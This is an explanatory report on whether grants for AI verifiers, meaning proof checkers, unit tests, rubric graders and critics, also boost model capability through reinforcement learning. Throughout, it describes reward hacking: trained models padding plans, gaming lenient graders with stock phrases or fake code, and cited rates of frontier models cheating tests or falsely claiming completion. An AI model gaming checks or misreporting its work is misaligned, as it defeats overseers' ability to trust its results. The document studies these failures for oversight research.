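# Capability side effects of funding verifiers for AI oversight

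## What verifiers are and why paying for them is disputed

In AI research, a verifier is any procedure for judging whether a piece of work, such as a proof, a program, an exam answer or a research paper, is correct or good. It might be a small program that checks logic line by line or a language model that grades the work. Funders who want people to keep control of capable AI systems pay for better verifiers because those systems increasingly produce work that people cannot easily judge for themselves. Others in the field object to some or all of this spending because the verdicts that help a person decide whether to trust a result can also be used to train a model, which usually makes it more capable.

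The Chinese company DeepSeek used one verifier for both purposes in 2025. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes a language model that reads a mathematical proof, lists its faults and scores it: 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for a sound one with small gaps, and 0 for one with a fatal error. The proofs came from another AI model, and marking them by hand got slower as the problems got harder and the errors subtler. So the team ran the verifier several times on each proof and gave the faults it found to human experts for review. The verifier's scores also served, without human involvement, as the reward for training a model to write proofs. In the last two rounds of training, an automatic pipeline built on the verifier replaced the human markers entirely. Using a large amount of computation on each problem, the finished model scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024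 Putnam, an undergraduate mathematics competition in which the best human score was 90.

DeepSeek wanted a stronger mathematical model from the start. The worry about grants is that a funder who pays for a verifier to help human experts also gets one that can be used to train stronger models.

### The terms

A grader is a verifier that scores open-ended work. It is usually a language model following a rubric, which is a list of written criteria. DeepSeek's verifier is a grader. Like any verifier, a grader can accept wrong work (a false accept) or reject correct work (a false reject).

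In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, each attempt receives a numerical score called the reward, and training makes the model more likely to repeat what scored well. OpenAI's *Exploring Model Graders for Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2025) describes this as exploring possible solutions and reinforcing the strategies that earn higher rewards. In commercial tools, scoring a test and scoring a training run are nearly the same job. OpenAI's *Graders*, the documentation for a product the company is now retiring, describes a single kind of grader that customers can use either to evaluate a model or to train it further. Customers of Microsoft's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* likewise define a grader that both measures the model's quality and guides its learning.

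Reward hacking means earning a high score from a verifier without doing what the task intended. OpenAI's documentation suggests comparing the grader's scores with those of human experts, since a model that scores well with the grader but badly with the experts may be reward hacking. The hack can be as simple as writing more. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (Goel, Hazra et al., 2025) trained a model to write research plans and found that the plans grew much longer. A longer plan has more chances to address each criterion, and language models used as judges tend to favor length anyway. The team had to impose a strict length limit on the final plan.

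Scalable oversight means supervising AI systems on tasks that unaided humans cannot judge reliably. Anthropic's *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022) frames the problem as supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task needs. Maja Trębacz of OpenAI put it more practically in the talk *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, saying that people's ability to verify code has to grow as fast as AI's ability to produce it. Even unreliable help can be useful, as in Anthropic's experiment, where people who could chat with an error-prone model did better on two question-answering tests than the model alone or than they did unaided.

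A capability externality is a gain in general AI capability caused by work done for safety. "Externality" comes from economics, where it means an effect that falls outside the deal between buyer and seller. If a safety funder had paid for DeepSeek's verifier to help the human markers, the proof-writing model's gain in capability would have been the externality.

### From proof checkers to critics

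The strictest verifiers are proof checkers. The best known, Lean, is a programming language in which mathematicians write theorems and proofs so exactly that a computer can check every step. The search for a proof can be messy, and a large AI system may do it. A compact program called the kernel then checks the resulting proof, which is written in a small core language. This property, which *Type Checking in Lean 4* calls the de Bruijn criterion, means that nobody has to trust the person or system that found the proof.

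A pass certifies that the proof establishes the formal statement, but not that the statement is the one somebody meant. According to the Lean reference manual, the check is meaningful if one believes that the formal statement matches its intended informal meaning and that whoever wrote the imported libraries was not cunningly malicious. Users can also add their own axioms. A false axiom makes anything provable, including that two equals five, and Lean cannot check that new axioms are consistent.

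This problem arises in practice as well as in logic. In November 2025 Aristotle, an AI system from the company Harmonic, produced a Lean proof for problem 124 on a public list of the mathematician Paul Erdős's questions. Thomas Bloom, who maintains the list, wrote in a Lean community (2025) discussion that the proof was correct for a problem Erdős had asked "in at least one source". But Erdős had left out a key hypothesis there, as Terence Tao explained in remarks quoted in Mindplex's *Harmonic’s AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle*. Nobody had noticed that without it the problem followed from a known result. No proof checker could have caught this, because the mistake was in the question. A person has to decide what the question is, as Quanta Magazine describes Bloom doing for problems that Erdős had stated ambiguously. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős*, a test in which AI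 systems must prove or disprove 68 such problems in Lean, also depends on people doing this work.

Most work is never written as a formal proof. Software is usually verified with unit tests, which are short scripts that run code on chosen inputs and compare the output with the expected one. Passing shows that the code behaves as expected on those inputs, but the code may still fail on inputs nobody thought of or contain security holes the tests don't reach. In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a talk on supervising AI on hard tasks, Leike (2024) worries that a capable model might plant security holes too subtle for anyone to notice and exploit them later.

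Checking against a reference answer is simpler still. Somebody stores the correct result, and the verifier compares the model's result with it. OpenAI's simplest grader returns 1 if two strings match and 0 if they do not. This method checks only the final answer, so a model can pass with flawed logic or errors that cancel out. Shao and colleagues report that models trained on final answers still often write invalid proofs and tend to approve invalid proofs when asked to judge them. Many tasks also have no final answer to compare.

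Rubric graders handle tasks such as writing a research plan, where nobody can store the one right answer. In the system that Goel and colleagues built at Meta, a language model read published papers and extracted a research goal and ten criteria for a good plan from each. A second model then graded new plans. For each criterion, it looked at the relevant part of the plan and listed which of seven general guidelines that part broke (one guideline is that the plan should have no overlooked flaws). A criterion counted as met only if the list was empty, and the score was the share of criteria met.

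A high score of this kind means that a language model found the listed features in the plan. Nobody ran the experiment, so the score doesn't show that the plan would work, and a plan may score well despite a flaw that none of the criteria cover. The criteria can also be wrong. Human experts in machine learning approved 84% of the extracted rubrics, which is respectable for an automatic process, but they did not approve the other 16%.

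A model critic writes out objections, with or without a score, and leaves someone else to decide whether they hold. *PaperCritic* (Ryu, Cho and colleagues, 2026) describes one built to help reviewers of scientific papers find claims that the evidence does not support. In its tests, Claude Opus 5, a large model from Anthropic, raised 74% of the serious concerns on a reference list, but only 29% of the points it made were both factually sound and serious enough to threaten a main claim. The PaperCritic model, which is far smaller and was trained for the job, raised 51% of the listed concerns, and 47% of its points met that standard. These figures need some caution because another language model did the marking. Its agreement with human experts was about as good as the experts' agreement with each other, which was only moderate.

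Critics also miss errors, some kinds more than others. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI reviewers. The best caught 71, the worst 30, and all of them together 93. The seven errors that every system missed were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake. Litvak did not count false alarms, so a system could have scored well by raising many objections.

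Training can make false alarms worse. Shao and colleagues noticed that their verifier could earn full reward by giving a bad proof the right low score while inventing the faults that justified it, so they trained another model to check whether the faults existed. Human reviewers can also filter out some false alarms. According to The Decoder, people using CriticGPT, an OpenAI critic for code, reported fewer imaginary errors than CriticGPT did alone. A clean report from a critic shows only that this critic found no faults.

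Verifiers further down this list apply to more kinds of work but guarantee less about it. The work that people most need help judging, such as AI-written research, mostly has to be checked with the verifiers near the bottom.

### The gap between producing and checking

All of this depends on checking being easier than producing, at least some of the time. For example, a programmer or a model may have to search through many possible designs to write a correct change to a large program, but a reviewer can show that a proposed change is wrong by testing one good suspicion. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in a written account with the same title as the talk, tried to measure this difference at OpenAI. They reduced the amount of computing an AI reviewer could use to look for serious bugs that people had already confirmed. The reviewer still caught a large share of the bugs with a small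 fraction of the computing that the code-writing model had used. Bugs that nobody had found before could not count in the reviewer's favor, and its performance fell faster on code written by a model than on code written by people.

Oversight requires that judging a result be easier than producing it, because the overseer is assumed to be less able than the system at the task. If the two were equally hard, a person who could not have done the work could not supervise it either. Leike hopes that evaluating a result is easier than producing it, that an AI assistant can make the evaluation easier again, and that evaluating the assistant is easier still.

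Training needs a gap between the verifier and the model for a different reason. A reward teaches a model only if it separates the model's better attempts from its worse ones. When Shao and colleagues asked their model to write a proof and assess it in one response, it tended to declare the proof correct even where the separate verifier easily found faults. A reward based on that self-assessment would have been nearly useless. Researchers can also create a gap. In the research-plan study, the grader was a copy of the model in training, but its grades were still useful because it had access to the rubric and the plan-writer did not. Maintaining a gap takes effort. As DeepSeek's proof-writer improved, its errors got harder to spot, and the team used more and more computing power on verification to keep up.

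In open-ended research, the gap can shrink until it is hard to use. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, with six days each and thousands of dollars of computing. The papers' own authors graded the results and rejected both. Grading took days of work by experts on the exact question, which is why the study covers only two papers. AI reviewers raised many of the same complaints, so part of that checking can probably be automated. A verifier that did it well would be valuable to anyone deciding whether to trust AI research and, for the same reason, to anyone training a model to do research.

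### The question for a funder

A verifier bought for one of these uses does not carry over perfectly to the other. A checker used in training should catch as many mistakes as possible, and false alarms do little harm there, but engineers soon ignore a reviewer that keeps raising them. Trębacz and colleagues conclude that a single verifier for both settings "risks failure in both". Still, people do take verifiers from one setting into the other. The survey *Can AI Be a Good Peer Reviewer?* (2026) describes CycleReviewer, a model that learned to imitate human reviewers' scores, and whose own scores then served as the reward for a second model that writes research manuscripts. The bar for such use may be low, since Goel and colleagues argue that a grader's scores can be imperfect as long as they point in the right direction.

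A funder considering a grant for a verifier has to weigh the help it gives human overseers against the capability it adds, counting only effects that would not have happened without the grant. Some people think such grants mostly subsidize AI capability, and others think they mostly buy safety. A third view is that it depends on what the verifier checks, who gets to use it, and how soon an AI laboratory would have built it anyway.

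## How a new verifier raises AI capability

A verifier adds to AI capability mainly through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which trains a model using the verifier's verdict on each attempt as the reward. The gain depends on what the model can already do and on the kinds of mistakes the verifier makes.

### The training loop

Most RLVR systems use group relative policy optimization (GRPO) or a close variant. The model writes several attempts at each problem, with enough randomness that they differ, and the verifier scores each one. The training program then adjusts the model so that attempts scoring above the problem's average become more likely and those scoring below it less likely. The adjusted model writes new attempts for the next round.

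The comparison produces a number called the advantage. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, give the standard formula:

A = (r − μ) / σ

Here r is the reward for one attempt, μ is the average reward in its group, and σ is the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which measures how much they vary.

Suppose the model makes eight attempts at a problem and two pass. The rewards are two 1s and six 0s, so μ is 0.25 and σ is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each passing attempt has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433, or about +1.73, and each failing attempt has an advantage of −0.25 / 0.433, or about −0.58. The update raises the probability of the wording in the two passing attempts and lowers it for the other six, in proportion to their advantages. If only one attempt had passed, its advantage would have been about +2.65, so a rare success strongly influences the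 update.

If all eight attempts pass, μ is 1, and if all eight fail, μ is 0. In both cases, r − μ is zero for every attempt, so the model learns nothing from the problem. Under this formula, a verifier can only train a model on problems that the model solves on some attempts but not all.

Two methods keep a single round of training from changing the model too much. Clipping removes the incentive to move a word's probability beyond a set limit in one update, and an optional penalty discourages drifting far from the starting model (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025, *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*).

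A verifier is so valuable to a developer because nobody has to write example solutions for this loop. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3 8B, a small open model, on 374 short Python exercises with three unit tests each. Its average score on 90 other exercises rose from 0.49 to 0.88. Each run took about 64 hours of computing on one high-end chip. Some of the rise may come from better formatting, because the model lost points for answers outside a code block, but the gain is still large for about 1,100 small tests.

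### Choosing answers and filtering data

A developer can also use a verifier to improve a model's answers without reinforcement learning. In best-of-N selection, the model writes N answers and the verifier picks one. If the model solves a problem a quarter of the time and the verifier never errs, selecting from eight answers gives a correct one with probability 1 − 0.75⁸, or about 90%. However, the developer has to pay for eight answers to every question, whereas it pays for training only once.

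Filtering training data works in a similar way. The model writes many answers, the verifier filters out the failures, and the developer trains the same model or another one to imitate the rest. In a variant, the developer keeps the failures too and trains the model to prefer the good answers over the bad ones.

False accepts hurt both methods, especially on harder problems. Suppose a verifier passes every correct answer and 10% of wrong ones. If the model is right 25% of the time, about 77% of the accepted answers are correct. If the model is right only 1% of the time, about 9% are, because the accepted wrong answers far outnumber the correct ones. Cutting the false-accept rate to 1% raises that 9% to about half. A verifier that seems fine on easy problems can therefore be nearly useless on problems at the edge of the model's ability, where a developer would most like to use it.

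### Verifier's law

The AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law* (2025), turned the importance of checking into a general claim. His verifier's law holds that a task gets easier to train AI on in proportion to how easy its solutions are to check, and that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. He lists five conditions that make a task easy to train on:

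1. Everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
2. Checking a solution takes seconds.
3. Many solutions can be checked at once.
4. The verdict closely tracks the real quality of the solution.
5. Solutions can be ranked by how good they are.

Wei's reasoning is that a network learns most when it can make many updates and each update carries a lot of information.

Proof checkers come close to meeting all five conditions. They return only pass or fail, not the graded score that the last condition requires, but Wei points out that averaging many pass-or-fail results gives one. Unit tests do almost as well, and the share of tests passed gives a natural ranking. They are weaker on the fourth condition, since code can pass the tests and fail elsewhere. Rubric graders are fast, easy to run in parallel and able to give graded scores, but people may disagree with the rubric and the grader may misapply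 it. A critic that only writes objections needs something else to turn them into a score. Human experts are too slow and too hard to scale. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, the researchers who had written the two papers needed days to grade a single line of work, which is too long for a training loop that needs a grade for each attempt.

Wei also argues that people can make a task easier to verify by doing some work in advance, such as preparing an answer key or writing test cases with good coverage. Many verifier grants pay for this work. When a team spends a year writing tests for a task, everyone who gets the tests can train AI on that task more easily.

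The law is a useful rule of thumb, but the evidence for it is thin. Wei does not measure the proportionality it claims. His main evidence is that AI has solved most of the benchmarks people have proposed, and that most of those are easy to verify. But he notes that a benchmark that fails the first four conditions would struggle to become popular, so the sample mostly leaves out the hard-to-verify tasks needed for a comparison.

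His best example is AlphaEvolve, a Google system that he describes as a clever form of guess-and-check. One problem it worked on was finding the smallest hexagon that holds eleven hexagons of side length one. The system only has to solve that one problem, so its solution does not need to carry over to others. A good verifier can therefore lead to new results even if the underlying model never improves.

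### Verifiers in new domains

DeepSeek's R1 model made RLVR famous in 2025, when verifiers were mostly fixed checks on mathematics and code. Plesner and colleagues credit R1 with showing that RLVR could produce a frontier model at relatively low cost.

A new verifier may also raise capability outside the domain it covers. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Tu, Wu et al., 2025) compares R1 with DeepSeek-V3 on factual questions. V3 left 480 questions unanswered and R1 left 81. On the questions that both attempted, R1 got 34.6% right and V3 got 27.5%, but R1's accuracy on the extra questions it attempted was only modest. Both models are finished products, so reinforcement learning may not explain the whole difference between them.

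Checks on final answers could not assess proofs, where the argument is what matters. The verifier that Shao and colleagues trained for DeepSeekMath-V2 scores the whole argument, and the model trained on those scores achieved a near-perfect Putnam result. The large amount of computation the model used on each problem also contributed to that result.

*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal et al., 2025) similarly uses a rubric grader's combined score as the reward for questions without a reference answer. According to Plesner and colleagues, developers have since used rubrics and model judges to extend RLVR to fields such as finance and law.

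The difficulty with long factual texts is instead that they contain too many claims to check. *RLAC* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained a critic to pick out one claim that was probably wrong, and an outside tool checked only that claim against Wikipedia. The critic was rewarded if the claim was wrong, and the writing model was rewarded if it was correct. Qwen3-8B wrote eight-sentence biographies of 120 people for training and 50 other people for testing. Training raised the share of its claims that were correct from 65% to 89%. The number of correct claims per text also rose slightly, so the model had not simply learned to say less. Training with a judge that scored whole texts without looking anything up reached only 72%. Checking every claim reached 87% but needed 5.7 times as many checks.

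The final accuracy may be overstated, because the tool that measured it also checked claims during training, and any errors the tool misses would count as correct. The reduction in checks is easier to trust. It means that a critic can make training in a domain practical even when individual claims can already be checked.

In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) went further, to what they call fuzzy tasks. They trained Qwen3-8B to write short stories and Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, to plan experiments in AI alignment research. A larger Claude model, standing in for a human expert, graded some of the work and explained each grade at length. Ye and Benton used these explanations to improve a cheap grader, trained the two models against that grader until it was no longer reliable, and then collected more explanations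 from the larger model.

Training a model directly on the expert's grades, to find the most it could gain, took roughly 100,000 grades and raised scores by 39 points out of 100 for stories and 18 for research plans. With the cheap grader fine-tuned on the expert's explanations, the story writer recovered about 80% of its gain using up to 20 times fewer expert grades, and the research planner recovered all of its gain using 10 times fewer. Putting the feedback into the cheap grader's instructions instead recovered at most about 35% of the gain in either task. For research plans, that was no better than using the cheap grader with no expert feedback.

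The model that played the expert also assigned the scores, so they show that the trained models got better at satisfying that expert, but not whether a human alignment researcher would prefer the new plans. Still, the method weakens two of Wei's conditions, because a verifier that is too slow and expensive to grade every attempt can still be used for training if a faster one learns to imitate it. Ye and Benton present their work as research on scalable oversight, but the same procedure would let a developer with a little expert time train models on tasks that have no automatic verifier.

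### New abilities or more reliable ones

Some researchers doubt that RLVR teaches models much that is new. They test this with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. If the model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, pass@k equals 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. At a large k such as 256, pass@k shows whether the model can solve the problem at all.

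Yue and colleagues compared several families of open models before and after RLVR on mathematics, code and questions about images, giving both versions the same number of attempts at each problem. The trained models solved more problems when allowed only a few attempts, but the original models overtook them as the number of attempts grew into the tens or hundreds. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, a model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more problems before RLVR than after it when given 128 attempts at each.

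A lucky guess at the final number counts as correct, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to problems that the models rarely solved. On one benchmark, the untrained model correctly answered 25 such problems and had at least one valid line of reasoning for 24 of them. The trained model also answered 25 and had valid reasoning for 23. Yue and colleagues conclude that RLVR makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce but narrows the range of problems it can solve. Training a model on the output of a stronger one did add new ways of reasoning.

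If they are right, the capability gain from a new verifier has a ceiling, because someone else has to build a model that can already do the task occasionally. But the gain can still be very large. A person who asks a model for help usually gets one answer and has no reliable way to find the good one among 256. Improvements that matter a great deal in practice can also barely change pass@256. If training raises a model's success rate on a problem from 2% to 50%, pass@256 only goes from 99.4% to 100%.

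Making a model more reliable on small steps can also help it complete long tasks. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) describes a "Multiplicative Barrier", where the chance of completing a chain of reasoning falls exponentially with its length. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time completes a 50-step task about once in 70,000 tries. At 95% per step, it succeeds about once in 13. The model can now do a task that was practically out of reach, without having learned any new kind of step.

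*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) disputes the reading of the pass@k results more directly, arguing that RLVR does teach models to solve new problems but that too much training hides it. With eight attempts per problem, even one success suggests a pass rate of about 1 in 8, and at that rate pass@256 is already essentially 100%. More training on the problem cannot raise that figure and can only make the model repeat its most common solutions, which seems to make it lose the ability to solve other problems.

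Chen and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model for 20 passes through a set of problems. Between the fifth pass and the last, average accuracy on two hard benchmarks rose from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256, the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts, fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. The model learned to solve some problems that it had originally failed 256 times, but it lost the ability to solve a larger number. When they trained only on problems where all eight attempts had failed, pass@256 rose above the original model's level. The group-average formula gives no signal on such problems, so this requires a form of training that can learn from failures alone.

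Other work supports both sides. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) reports 13 internal features linked to reasoning that were absent early in training but clearly present at the end. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) is closer to the view of Yue and colleagues. Its method keeps a model from losing rare solutions, but adding new ones still requires other tools, such as a stronger teacher or a sequence of increasingly difficult problems.

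The disagreement is partly about measurement. Tu and colleagues found that several widely cited gains shrink or disappear when the trained and untrained models get the same number of attempts and the test questions have not leaked into the training data. They still consider RLVR effective. For funders, the practical point is that the same verifier has a larger effect as models improve. A grader for research plans adds little when models never write a good plan but can add a lot once one plan in eight is good.

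### How much error training can absorb

Verifiers make many mistakes. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites an analysis in which over 38% of the answers that a rule-based checker rejected were correct. Such a checker may reject 12/36 because the stored answer is 1/3. Language models used as judges tend to make the opposite mistake and accept wrong answers. The paper cites false-accept rates of 35% to 67% for wrong answers that merely open with a stock phrase about solving the problem step by step.

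Training can still work with a surprisingly high rate of verifier errors if the errors are random, meaning unrelated to what the answer says. Suppose a verifier accepts 20% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of correct ones. A correct answer then receives an average reward of 0.9 and a wrong one 0.2, so the difference is 0.7 instead of 1. In general, the difference is 1 minus the false-accept rate minus the false-reject rate. As long as it is positive, training still pushes the model toward correct answers, but with a weaker signal.

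Plesner and colleagues tested this on their Python exercises by flipping test results at random. When they flipped results in up to 20% of the groups of attempts, the trained model scored within one percentage point of the model trained on clean results. At 30% it was about two points behind, and at 40% it did much worse. The uncertainty is larger than the gaps at 20% and 30%, and the true loss at 20% could plausibly be almost three points.

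This kind of error was also mild. Each flip reversed all the results for a whole group of attempts, which exactly reverses their advantages. At a 20% error rate, 20% of the updates push the wrong way and cancel out another 20%, leaving 60% of the original signal on average. When Plesner and colleagues instead flipped results for individual attempts or individual tests, a 10% error rate lowered the best score from 0.90 to about 0.86, although they ran each of these settings only twice.

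Earlier researchers disagreed about how much random error is acceptable. In Egashira and colleagues' summary of the dispute, Lv and colleagues (2025) found little loss with up to 40% of verdicts flipped, while Zhu and Kang (2026) found that training collapsed when they replaced the correct answers with random ones and produced smaller gains when they used another model's wrong answers. These results conflict less than they appear to, because a reward based on random answers contains no information about which attempts are right, so the model can't learn from it.

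### Mistakes that a model can learn to exploit

Real verifiers' mistakes usually follow a pattern. For example, a checker that rejects 12/36 when the correct answer is 1/3 will do so every time, and a stock phrase that gets a wrong answer past a judge will keep working. *Pitfalls of Rule- and Model-based Verifiers* found that model-based verifiers were much more accurate than rule-based ones on a fixed set of answers. But during training, the model being trained found patterns that the model-based verifiers wrongly accepted, and its rewards rose without a matching gain in ability. So a verifier's accuracy before training can be a poor guide to its value in training.

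To study such mistakes, Egashira and colleagues trained small models to add and subtract decimal numbers, a task on which a perfect verifier raised the success rate from about 20% to about 90%. They then deliberately added one systematic error at a time to the verifier.

A verifier that wrongly rejects correct answers in a consistent pattern mostly slows learning. When the verifier rejected correct answers written in a common mathematical format, the models stopped using the format and learned arithmetic almost as well. Even a verifier that rejected everything in English stopped them only briefly. One model started answering in Chinese, and another added repetitive text that confused the language detector.

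False accepts that followed a pattern were worse. When the verifier accepted answers that were close to correct, the models learned to get close and stopped improving. By about the 50th step the verifier was accepting nearly every wrong answer, so almost all attempts had the same reward and the advantages vanished. When the verifier accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly", the models opened with that word and still reasoned mostly correctly, but their accuracy leveled off below what they could have reached. When the accepted word was "python", they wrote pretend code with invented output, and their accuracy fell almost to zero.

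The overall error rate did not predict these outcomes. A verifier that accepted near misses on only one side of the correct answer made fewer errors at the start than one that accepted them on both sides, but it produced worse models. This is probably because it steadily pushed the models toward guessing too high or too low. The task was simple and the flaws were artificial, so the study shows that patterned errors can produce worse models, but not how often this happens in commercial training.

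In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) asked whether lenient or strict verifiers do more harm. Measuring harm requires knowing the true score for every answer, so they chose a task where a program can compute it. The model had to explain why a set of access rules allowed or blocked an action, and a perfect explanation named only the factors that mattered. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model against the true score and against several flawed versions of it. Before training, the model's true score was 0.731.

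Two runs with the exact verifier ended at 0.838 and 0.905. A lenient verifier checked only whether the listed factors were enough to settle the decision, and the model learned to list nearly everything, in one case eight factors when only three mattered. In the first of two runs, the lenient verifier gave the final explanations an average score of 0.940, while their true score had dropped to 0.667. With a verifier that checked only the decision, the model was almost always right, so every attempt in a group usually passed, and the model learned nothing from 137 of the 150 training steps.

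Lenient verifiers did about 2.3 times as much damage as strict ones for the same amount of error in the original experiments, and about 3.2 times as much in a replication, though the second figure is very uncertain, with a plausible range from 1 to 10.5. These ratios depend heavily on how Arunkumar and colleagues adjusted for how often each verifier preferred the worse of two explanations and for how many training steps had any effect. In the unadjusted scores, two runs with random errors of 15% ended at 0.678 and 0.648, hardly better than the lenient verifier's 0.667 and 0.639. They also mention a study of school mathematics problems in which random false rejects hurt more than random false accepts.

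The size of the harm did not replicate well either. The measured harm from the first lenient verifier was 0.218 in the original setup and between 0.017 and 0.096 in ten later runs. The verifier still did some harm in all ten runs, and the model padded its explanations every time. This agrees with the arithmetic experiments. A model can often avoid false rejects by changing how it answers, but false accepts reinforce the wrong behavior.

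Flaws in a learned grader tend to emerge gradually. Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this in 2023 by treating one reward model as the truth and training against an imperfect copy of it. With more training, the copy's score keeps rising, while the true score rises at first and then falls. Researchers call this decline over-optimization. Ye and Benton saw it within a few hundred training steps when they used their cheap grader without expert help. Their graders trained only on the expert's numerical scores also failed sooner than those trained on the full explanations. A better grader can thus delay the start of the decline and let a developer train for longer.

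### What extra accuracy is worth

If training tolerates random error, making an already decent verifier more consistent adds little capability. In the Python experiments, going from 20% random flips to none would have raised the model's score by perhaps one point. The stronger signal might let a developer train with less compute, but the final model would be much the same.

Removing false accepts that a model can exploit should add more capability. The arithmetic models ended near zero with one such flaw and near 90% without it. Plesner and colleagues made a less artificial comparison by replacing the unit tests with language models that predicted whether the code would pass. The trained model's best score was 0.70 with a judge of 4 billion parameters and 0.87 with a judge of 30 billion, close to the 0.90 from real tests. Each result comes from a single run, and the judges differed in the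 number and pattern of their errors, so the gap can't be attributed to false accepts alone. It suggests that a judge's quality can matter a good deal when its errors are realistic.

A careful verifier can add capability even when it is too expensive to use constantly. Egashira and colleagues used a perfect verifier for one training step in ten and a flawed one for the rest. This repaired most of the damage where learning had stalled, but they needed the perfect verifier every second step where accuracy had collapsed. A slow verifier funded for occasional audits could therefore still be useful to a developer.

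These experiments used models with at most 9 billion parameters and mostly short tasks, and nobody has shown that the same thresholds hold for the largest models. Even so, the results suggest that grants raise capability most when they fund verifiers for tasks that had no usable reward before, or fixes for false accepts that models have learned to exploit. Small reductions in random error probably add much less.

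## What oversight gains from better verifiers

People who oversee AI systems can use a verifier to reward good behavior in training, to help human reviewers, to audit finished work, or to judge safety research done by AI systems. The evidence that verifiers help is much stronger for some of these uses than for others.

### Cleaner rewards

During training, the verifier scores a model's attempts, exactly as it does in training that raises capability. An overseer cares about the habits those scores produce. A coding model that rigs a test gets the same reward as one that fixes the bug, unless the verifier detects the rigging.

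Models sometimes cheat when they can't complete a task honestly. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) cites developers' own reports on impossible coding tasks, where Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 lied about having finished in 29% of samples. These rates overstate how often models cheat on ordinary tasks, since cheating is the only way to pass an impossible one.

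A better verifier prevents a safety problem if learning to cheat on badly checked coding tasks makes a model less honest in general. If the model cheats only on those tasks, the verifier mainly gives the developer a model that codes better.

A reward for the result alone also ignores how the model got there. An AI agent that phones a bank for a customer may settle a dispute faster by skipping a required identity check. *RLVP* (Li and Shi, 2026) keeps the reward for the outcome and adds a second signal for conduct. A program with fixed rules checks each action as the agent takes it, and the agent receives a penalty for breaking a rule or a credit for meeting an obligation.

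The second signal can teach the model something even when the first cannot. Under group-average training, a model learns only from differences between its attempts at the same task. Li and Shi write the total reward as R = O + βΦ, where O is the outcome, Φ is the score for conduct and β is its weight. The variance of the reward within a group of attempts is then:

Var(R) = Var(O) + β²Var(Φ) + 2βCov(O, Φ)

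If every attempt fails, O is the same for all of them, so the first and last terms are zero. But some attempts usually break more rules than others, so the middle term remains and the model can still learn.

On simulated customer-service and system-administration tasks, agents trained only on outcomes solved the tasks but broke rules in nearly every episode. With the second signal, nearly all episodes were free of violations and success stayed high. Li and Shi also trained a 4-billion-parameter model on TerminalBench, where an agent types real commands into a computer. It averaged 0.66 violations per episode with the penalty and 3.71 without it. It also issued about three times as many productive commands with the penalty, so it was not avoiding violations by doing less. But it completed few tasks either way, about 10% with the penalty and 12% without it, so this test can't show whether penalties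 would hold back a more competent agent.

Training with the penalty alone, without a reward for the outcome, produced an agent that completed nothing in every run, because doing nothing breaks no rules. The method also needs rules that a program can check one action at a time, so it suits a rule against deleting a database much better than a rule against misleading a customer.

This is one of the more favorable cases for a funder worried about capability, because the penalties improved conduct without a visible gain in task success. Still, effects on conduct and capability are hard to separate completely. Li and Shi use the same kind of check to give credit for verified progress, and the agent becomes competent after fewer attempts when partial progress is within reach.

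### Help for human reviewers

A verifier can also give its findings to a person, who then makes the judgment. OpenAI's CriticGPT is a well-known early example. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained it to find faults in code written by ChatGPT. To check whether its critiques found real faults, they paid programmers to insert subtle bugs into the code and describe each one. The same programmers then ranked several critiques of the altered code. A second model learned to predict these rankings, and its predictions became the reward for training the critic.

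In OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (McAleese et al., 2024), judges preferred model critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time on code with inserted bugs. The paper reports a 63% preference on naturally occurring bugs, but it also gives 63% as the preference over ChatGPT's critiques, so it is unclear which comparison the number describes. The human critics were contractors who typically spent about 50 minutes on each piece of code, and McAleese and colleagues say that some people could surely do better.

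They also ran the critic on ChatGPT training data that a human had rated flawless, most of which was not code. Where the critic raised a problem, people reviewed the answer again, and in 24% of cases they lowered its rating substantially. When a second person reviewed answers rated flawless without the critic, this happened only 6% of the time. The comparison probably overstates the critic's advantage somewhat, because the 24% seems to count only answers where the critic had raised a problem.

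People working with CriticGPT wrote much more thorough critiques than people working alone. But their critiques were no more thorough than CriticGPT's own, and the reviewers mainly helped by removing false alarms. This is useful, but they still depended on CriticGPT to find the problems.

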